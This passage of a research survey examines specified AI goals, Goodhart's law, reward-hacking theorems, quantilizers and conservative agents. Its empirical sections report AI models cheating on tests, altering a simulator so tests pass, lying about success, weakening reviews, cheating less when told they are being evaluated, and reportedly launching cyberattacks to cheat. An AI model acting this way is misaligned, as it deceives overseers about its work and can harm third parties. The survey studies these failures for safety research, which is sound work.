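This hope is reasonable only if the errors are random. Suppose the right location has 60% of the weight, and the user there scores a good action 0.8 and a bad one 0.3. If the other 40% is noise that gives every action 0.5 on average, the good action wins by 0.68 to 0.38. But if a hostile AI has forged the files and controls that 40%, it can score the good action 0 and the bad one 1, and the bad action wins by 0.58 to 0.48. Leake thinks random errors are probably manageable and hostile ones much harder. One suggestion is to replace the average with a bargaining rule called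 Rose, which is designed to resist threats. Leake also wanted someone who knows more physics to check whether a superintelligence could forge any file if quantum mechanics implies many worlds. Another open problem is that somebody might launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week.

The choice of person also matters. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the result could depend on whose brain Christiano would model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even simplifying the model is an ethical decision. Hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people compassionate. QACI avoids this last problem because it refers to an actual person with a body, but the other problems remain. Yudkowsky insisted that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Leake regards QACI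 as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition, but that is true only if the chosen user decides to consult everyone else's wishes.

Leake has a good reply to the charge that QACI would lock in one person's present values. A reasonable user would ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and philosophers can keep working out how to resolve conflicts, rather than write down her current opinions. Some values would still be fixed, such as not wanting to become someone who wishes everyone to suffer, and Leake thinks we should want those fixed.

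Reflection may not lead everyone, or even one person, to a single answer. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists possible non-convergence as one of the proposal's two main problems, and Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints. In the discussion of a related proposal, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one reader objected that people's basic norms leave their moral views badly under-determined, and that the status games they are playing determine much of the rest. *On the limits of idealized values* adds the problem of circularity. To choose between two ways of idealising a person, we need some view about which idealised version is better, and that is what the idealised person was supposed to tell us. It concludes that without strong empirical assumptions, an idealised self is ill-suited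 to be an authoritative standard of value.

Yudkowsky's proposal handles disagreement better than QACI. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, his AI leaves the options open. QACI combines whatever scoring functions it finds and produces a top-scoring option even if those functions have little in common.

### What Worley requires of the human side

Coherent extrapolated volition and QACI specify whose wishes count and at what stage of reflection. Gordon Worley's formal statement of the alignment problem leaves that open, and asks what it means to align a system A with any values at all. His first version considers an agent H (humanity, for example) and a set X of choices. A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X,

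U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Only the order of each agent's utilities matters, because the two agents' utilities have no common scale. As written, the condition is satisfied by a system that gives every choice the same utility, since U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) then always holds. Such a system is indifferent between curing a patient and killing him. Replacing both ≤ signs with < rules it out. The change also better fits Worley's stated intention to let A have any preference where H is indifferent.

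He then relaxes what the definition demands of H. People's preferences are often inconsistent, so no utility function can represent them, and his second version uses a bare preference ordering in which x ≼ y means that the agent likes y at least as much as x. A is aligned if x ≼_H y implies x ≼_A y. Later versions allow for the fact that A and H understand the options differently, and that each has only a model of the other. The final one has two conditions:

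1. If y ranks at least as high as x in A's model of H's preferences, it does so in A's own preferences.
2. If y ranks at least as high as x in H's model of A's preferences, it does so in H's own preferences.

The first condition alone would be too weak, because a system with a very crude model of people could easily meet it and nobody could tell. Together, the two conditions require A to learn H's values and H to know enough about A to believe that A shares them. Worley states the conditions in terms of conscious thoughts and assumes that any real AI would be conscious, but they make sense without that assumption. They also require a way to combine the thoughts of all humanity, and he concedes that finding one would probably mean answering many fundamental questions in ethics.

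The second condition arguably concerns trust more than alignment. If H comes to misunderstand the system, the system stops being aligned even though it hasn't changed. Still, the condition reveals a drawback of reflective goals. Fred asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. A system that hands him box B gives him what he would want if he knew, but to him it seems to ignore his request. Fred can open the box and find out why, but Yudkowsky defines a long-distance volition as one that the present person finds incomprehensible. A system acting on such a volition seems unable to meet Worley's second condition.

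### Computing the goal and installing it

No computer could evaluate Score exactly, because it ranges over infinitely many universes and the user's answer may contain mathematical questions that no program can settle. Leake replies that exact calculation is unnecessary. Anyone who knows a boy can judge whether he is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle, without simulating history from the big bang. An AI smarter than us could guess at least as well, and it could also ask people for help.

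That is a fair answer for questions about the boy. It is much less convincing for a chain of a thousand imagined weeks of moral philosophy, especially since nobody can check the guess without ever observing the true score. One reader of Leake's dialogue objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all, whereas a good plan would let people raise a system's abilities gradually. Christiano came to worry similarly about his 2012 definition, because an AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract goal. QACI also includes no way to correct a bad guess afterwards. Leake has defended this against Remmelt Ellen's view that control requires detecting and correcting errors.

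The least developed part of the proposal is how to give an AI such a goal. Leake assumes a system that does its best to answer a mathematical question, but doesn't describe how to build one, and asks anyone with ideas to share them privately because publishing them could be dangerous. Developers can't reward a system for choosing actions with a high Score, as they would in ordinary training, because nobody can calculate Score for even one action. They could instead train the system on mathematical problems with answers they can check, and hope that it treats this problem the same way. But a system that had learned only to satisfy the checker would behave the same during training as one that was trying to answer the question.

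A reader of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* asked to see the approach tried first on easier problems, such as making an AI maximise the amount of diamond in the world. This would be a useful test because the definition of diamond isn't in philosophical dispute, so a failure would point to a problem with the method and not with ethics. *The Plan* (2025) instead proposes to understand the concepts an AI has already learned, find a good target among them, and redirect the system's search towards it. The goal would then not have a fixed mathematical definition, and any error in the learned concept would become an error in U.

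## What follows when the specified goal is slightly wrong

An assistant that infers U from behaviour will get it partly wrong, and so will a system that has to guess what its user would have written. Both end up with a *proxy objective*, which captures only part of the true goal. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Exam results, for instance, no longer track what students know when the students have enough at stake to cheat.

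Goodhart's law doesn't hold everywhere. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small simulated environments, gave each a true reward and a proxy, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The paper treats each reward function as a direction and measures a proxy's error as its angle from the true reward. At an angle of zero, the two functions rank all policies identically. In the smallest example, a modest error makes no difference because training still ends at the same policy, but past a critical angle it ends at a different one. The paper also gives a rule that stops training before the true reward can fall. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle, and a developer who cautiously sets a high limit will stop early even when the proxy is good.

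### One attribute left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that is correct about the attributes it includes but omits others. A human cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U increases with each of them. The robot's proxy depends on only J < L of them. Resources are finite, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a cost that also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

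If the process settles anywhere, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

That may be harmless if the floors are comfortable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation is guarantedly ruinous, in the sense that it eventually pushes U below any level u one cares to name:

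1. For every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
2. The floor of at least one unmentioned attribute is low enough.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, a robot could fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

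A video feed with two attributes, ad revenue r and community well-being w, illustrates the theorem. True utility is r + w, but the proxy is r alone. Users have limited attention, so 2ʳ + 2ʷ ≤ 64, and each further point of either attribute takes twice as much attention as the last.

| Revenue | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 5.58 | 9.58 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 5.58 | 4.00 | 9.58 |
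| 5.91 | 2.00 | 7.91 |
| 5.98 | 0.00 | 5.98 |
| 6.00 | −10.00 | −4.00 |

The robot does some good at first, but after the second row the loss of well-being outweighs each gain in revenue. Revenue can never reach 6, but the robot keeps pursuing ever smaller gains, and well-being falls as far as its floor allows. The feed loses over a third of its initial value if the floor is 0, and utility ends at about −994 if the floor is −1,000.

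Omitting even a minor attribute can do great harm. If well-being counted for only a hundredth as much as revenue, utility would start at 4.06, and the robot would do net harm only if the floor on well-being were below about −194. But the loss would still grow without limit as the floor was lowered. In this model, the danger of a small error depends less on the weight of the omitted attribute than on how far that attribute can fall.

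In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a feed has four attributes and the proxy includes only two of them. Whichever two the designer picks, users are eventually worse off than they were at the start.

### Changing the goal along the way

The same paper proves that there are ways to avoid this problem if U and C are smooth and neither attributes nor resources bring increasing returns. One is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the feed example, this robot could do nothing, because users have no spare attention and it could raise revenue only by reducing well-being. It would also need to know which attributes to leave unchanged, but the problem arose because the designer couldn't list them.

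The other way is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could wreck well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before she reacts, so the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which never sacrifices more of an attribute the proxy omits than its gains require. The human should then include in the proxy the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility per unit of resource. At the start, a unit of attention adds three times as much utility through revenue as through well-being, so she names revenue. At 5 and 5 the sensitivities are equal, and she stops the robot at this best possible state.

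With more attributes, this procedure can stop before it reaches the best state. Combining the two remedies makes it converge on the optimum, provided that the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds everything else constant.

These results require that people can keep correcting the goal, which seems much more realistic than requiring a correct goal. But the human must know what she cares about most at each moment, the robot must change the world slowly compared with her reactions, and it must not interfere with her updates to the goal, which is the off-switch problem again.

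### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Omission is only one way to be wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. They write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected total reward under two reward functions, and call the pair *hackable* if there are two available policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

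A proxy reward function and the true reward function are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy to another improves the proxy score while making the true result worse.

In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean for an owner who values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but the robot can only increase its reward by cleaning at least one more rewarded room, which is worth as much to the owner as the kitchen.

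This safe proxy stops being safe if the robot may act at random. The proxy ranks a policy with a 10% chance of cleaning the attic above one that is certain to clean the kitchen, because it gives the first a value of 0.1 and the second 0. The owner values them at 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them scores every policy the same. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Unless two sets of weights favour the same changes in the same proportions, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't prevent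 this, because those sets still contain every small variation on some policy.

If the policies are limited to a finite list, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified. The same paper proves a parallel result for errors in the world model. On any large set of policies, a model whose ranking differs at all from the true one will rank some pair the wrong way round. Limiting the policies to a finite list doesn't guarantee that this can be avoided, but planning over a short enough horizon keeps the loss from a wrong ranking below a chosen ε. Outcome bounds that rely on a world model therefore have a version of this problem too.

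The definition is very strict. It treats a reversal that lowers the true score by a millionth of a point the same as a disaster, and it includes reversals that no training process would ever find. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to solve climate change, yet a proxy that undervalues that policy is hackable. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out any assurance that a better score can never mean a worse result, but it doesn't show how bad the result will be.

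### Catastrophe from competence

Most known cases of reward hacking are benign. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when it becomes catastrophic. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

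In the model, a true reward r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer first supplies a proxy reward r̂. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome in its environment, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or about human wishes achieves at most the *contemporary value* V₀. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. An agent that knows the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary goal achieves at most the *primordial value* V̄, which the paper takes to be near zero because a world rearranged to suit such a goal would probably contain little that we value. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two, so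 under these assumptions an incompetent agent is safe.

The main theorem is a lower bound on how much a safe proxy must reveal about the true reward, in bits:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with the stated probabilities of heads, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy has to rank about a million outcomes correctly before the agent reaches one it can produce.

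Marklund and colleagues use the running example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid at serious risk of a huge blackout. The designer can patch this failure after noticing it, but there are too many other possible failures to list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient set of fallbacks might number in the millions or billions.

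The formula gives much smaller figures under milder assumptions. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information to convey about human wishes, but not obviously impossible. The requirement reaches terabytes for a single outcome only if safe outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. This may well be true of raw computer logs, since nearly all of them would be noise, but a short rule could exclude the noise.

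The theorem doesn't account for short rules that cover many outcomes. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that people dislike one world without breathable air doesn't help predict whether they would dislike another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching the group that is easiest to reach. They argue that p would still be tiny if similar outcomes can be reached in exactly the same circumstances.

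That argument is weak for broad groups. One example is the set of all futures in which the agent does nothing and the operators run the grid as before. If people value those futures about equally, they form a group that the agent can nearly always reach, so p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem then no longer shows that a safe proxy is hard to write, though it may still be. The result is best read as a proof about wishes with little pattern, so how far it applies to people depends mainly on how much pattern human wishes have.

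A further theorem on capability, which the paper names Goldilocks' Law, applies when some of the best uninformed policies would turn out better than others. However few bits the designer conveys, there is then some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than V₀. The proof shows only that value starts to rise as pressure increases from zero, so the guaranteed gain may be very small, and the theorem doesn't give the level of pressure at which a developer should stop.

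Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting capability by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to a base policy, an idea developed further in work on quantilizers. Because this also limits the system's usefulness, they put more hope in continually updating the objective, using feedback on the agent's actions and questions about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover continual updating. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, using a quite different model, also conclude that the dangerous step is fixing the goal in advance.

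### Are real systems like this?

The theorem is about perfect maximisers, but no existing system searches all possible policies for the best one. Developers train a model for a limited time and then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues concede that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it, and they leave the conditions under which it is safe to future work. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the results apply to any objective from a modern industrial pipeline, because the objectives may qualify while the systems trained on them don't maximise them perfectly.

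According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), whether errors in a learned objective do harm depends largely on how often this proxy makes extreme errors. If they are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can get an enormous score by very rarely producing an output that the proxy greatly overrates. Its usual behaviour hardly changes, so a penalty for straying from a base policy doesn't prevent this, and true quality doesn't improve. If extreme errors are rare enough, or the reward has an upper limit, this failure doesn't arise.

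Measured errors in learned objectives are large and systematic. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, the networks that score answers during training, on pairs of one good answer and one written to exploit the scorer. The models' average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On pairs that tested the removal of hedges, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. Training against that model would teach a system to sound more certain than it should.

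AI systems do exploit errors in their specified goals. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding models tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses ordinary tasks with tools, and its cheating rates range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model with less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%, which suggests that optimising against a score encourages cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on how many loopholes a test contains and what counts as exploiting one.

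*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, collects larger numbers. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on early versions of one set of tasks. The company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on a coding benchmark came from looking up a known solution. In an earlier METR test, adding the instruction "please do not reward hack" only cut the rate of cheating from 80% to 70%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

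Most of this is cheating on tests, which hurts nobody directly. But Rogero also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, which had not been given a malicious goal, carried out cyberattacks on the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. The research group Transluce found flagrant or highly consequential misconduct, such as lying about success or weakening a review, in nearly 2% of one set of transcripts from real coding sessions.

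The objection is partly right, because no recorded case resembles the unlimited losses in the theorems, and real optimisation has limits. But today's systems are already strong enough to exploit harmful errors in their objectives without being perfect maximisers.

It is less clear that the problem grows with capability. Rogero calls the evidence mixed, and the newest models from some companies cheat much less. In December, Faisal (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*) reported that in tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI found that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour of all kinds about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

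A low cheating rate on a test may not carry over to ordinary use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that how often a model cheats in one setting doesn't predict how often it cheats in another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small, tentative study, measured an average cheating rate of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, though, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can also recognise a test without being told, its measured rates will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

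Testing agents one at a time can also understate how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

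## Quantilizers: limiting harm without defining it

A wrong proxy objective usually does the most harm when a system optimises it hard, so Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting the optimisation. In her example, an AI that maximises trading profits may crash the stock market because its goal includes only money. A *quantilizer* with the same goal starts from a trusted *base distribution*, such as the actions a human trader might take, weighted by how likely she is to take them. It ranks those actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

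Suppose the trader is equally likely to choose any of 100 plans, one of which would crash the market. If that plan makes the most money, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the ten most profitable plans, so it picks that plan 10% of the time. At q = 1 it copies the trader.

### The guarantee

Write π₀(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction q raises the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of each action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

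E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a)c(a) = (1/q) E_π₀[c].

The designer doesn't have to specify c, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost function. The designer only needs to know that the base distribution has a low expected cost. If c is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe, so the inequality bounds that probability even if nobody has defined which actions are catastrophic.

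Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy utility among all strategies that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this the important part of her work. If a designer knows only a limit on the average true cost under the base distribution, no other method offers a better guarantee.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs being non-negative. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proved that if the effects omitted from the proxy can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the base distribution has any guarantee. Suppose the omitted effects of a trader's actions are worth +100 half the time and −100 the other half. They average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half and lose 100 every time. A designer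 must therefore count the trader's harms without subtracting the good she does.

### A thousand actions

Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever has happened before, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's risk is then at most one in ten thousand per action. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the risk over 1,000 actions is at most 10%.

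| Actions | Base distribution, union bound | Quantilizer, union bound | Quantilizer, if every action carries the maximum risk independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100% | 63% |

After 10,000 actions, the union bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the bound at 1% over 1,000 actions would require a q of at least 0.1. Over 100,000 actions, no value of q would keep it at 1%, because the bound for the base distribution is already 10%.

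Quantilizers limit harm less tightly when it takes a combination of actions. Suppose a crash requires three unusual trades in a row. A human makes each trade 1% of the time, and all three once in a million attempts. If those trades also rank in the top 1% by expected profit, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes all three every time. Over a sequence of n actions, the probability of harm can rise to 1/qⁿ times the base probability, which here is a factor of a million. MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

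A quantilizer could instead rank whole sequences of actions, which would bring the risk of this crash back down to one in ten thousand. But picking from the top 1% of a human's possible careers gains little over hiring the best of a hundred traders. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that a computer can find the best cautious policy for many-step problems in polynomial time. The method treats the unknown harm as a penalty added to the reward, so it can account for a dangerous combination of trades only if the current state includes the earlier ones.

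### Finding a base and staying useful

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is safe, and a uniform distribution over all possible actions would not be. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers with a uniform base. Human behaviour is a more natural choice, but normal human behaviour changes. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a maximiser if such delegation would be bizarre under the base distribution. That condition was easier to assume in 2015 than now, when programmers delegate work to AI agents every day.

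Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with faulty proxies. A maximiser rewarded for moving a car rightward parked it on a hill and never reached the finish. Another, rewarded for leaning forward, made a hopping robot fall over. A third, rewarded for its pinball score, trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of human players in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

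A simpler method, called best-of-N, is to draw N actions from the base distribution and take the best. An action has to be drawn before it can be chosen, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N, and N = 100 gives the same limit as q = 0.01. Developers use this method with language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger, and offers ways to stop near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that the scoring model is unsure about, because that model is reliable only on typical answers. Training a system to behave as a quantilizer without drawing all those samples is harder, and a contributor to a discussion hosted by Forethought calls it an open problem.

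Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let data determine how far a system may depart from a safe policy. Their method caps how much more likely an optimised policy may make any action than the safe policy does. It uses records of the safe policy's behaviour to estimate the harm under each cap, starts with the most cautious, and stops before the estimate exceeds a tolerance α. If losses lie between 0 and M, the expected loss is at most

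α + max(α, M − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change if one record were replaced. The theorem assumes that the safe policy already meets the tolerance and that the records are weighted exactly, which the method can only approximate in practice. In a synthetic test modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's proposals soon became infeasible. Moderate caps gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because they wasted fewer trials.

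This method loses the quantilizer's main advantage because it requires someone to define and measure the harm. It also needs a lot of data to certify that a harm is very rare. With n records, the estimate includes an allowance of at least M/(n + 1) for the next, unseen case, so a tolerance of one catastrophe in ten thousand actions requires at least 9,999 records.

### When the base is only an imitation

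Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, so developers train a model to predict what people do. When they later train a language model to earn rewards, they usually penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail to constrain a capable agent.

Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button. Her imitator can't rule out a press and gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that presses the button with the same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. However small ε is, an agent and a trusted person can both be within ε of the imitator while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

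The main theorem is about an ideal imitator ξ, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that computes x. There is a constant d such that, for every utility function U and every event E that happens for the first time after a history h, and for any value v below the best achievable according to ξ, some policy π has a value above v and satisfies

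KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / log 2.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about people with another that makes the same predictions until E and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of U. No data from before E can distinguish the two, and the second program is longer by only the total in square brackets, so the imitator must give the second hypothesis some weight. If an agent switches to maximising U after E, the small probability of that switch adds to the divergence once, and the agent's later actions add almost nothing. If the switch adds 1,000 bits and the agent then takes a million actions, the average divergence is a thousandth of a bit per action.

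More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A quantilizer that ranks whole lifetimes with q = 0.01 would be safe from a switch that requires 1,000 bits of divergence, because its total divergence can't exceed log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A quantilizer that ranks single actions can diverge by up to 6.6 bits on each one, so it could in principle accumulate enough divergence for the switch after 151 actions.

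Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, with rewards for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowed divergence early on to establish a pattern of saying nothing, which drew empty replies that earned a neutral score. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's teacher in about 89% of comparisons. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with little divergence. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple enough to require little divergence, and real language models only roughly resemble the ideal imitator in the theorem.

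### Agents that respect precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already introduced an agent that avoids causing anything that has never happened before. The agent assigns probabilities to many world models and updates them as it learns. At each step, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability exceeds β, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among them. It sometimes lets a trusted mentor act instead, and always does so if every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

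The safety theorem assumes that the true world μ is among the agent's models, that these include every model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive number. Let E be any event that a program within matching limits can recognise. Then, over the agent's whole lifetime,

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

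Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world, and c_E w(μ) is the prior probability of a variant that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. No experience before E can rule out this variant. If β is high enough, the variant stays among the models the agent considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor.

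This bound doesn't weaken with each action, as the quantilizer's does. It also covers harm from many small acts, since E can be the act that takes total pollution past a limit. The designer doesn't have to define E, but β may have to be extremely close to 1. If the variant has a prior probability of one in a billion, keeping the failure probability to 1% requires 1 − β to be 10⁻¹¹.

The theorem also applies to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cure a disease either. It can still outperform its mentor at familiar tasks. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, heads earns twice the reward, and the agent learns to favour heads. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, but they don't show how long either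 takes. The agent could be run only with a very simple set of models.

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar remedy for imitation, using the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model always counts as plausible. As long as it does, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. This solves the button problem, but there is no practical version yet.

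### How much help is enough

Both remedies depend on a mentor who can answer questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how many questions an agent needs to ask. They calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step. They assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, for any agent that asks on a share of steps that approaches zero as the horizon grows, there are worlds with a perfectly safe mentor where the agent's probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

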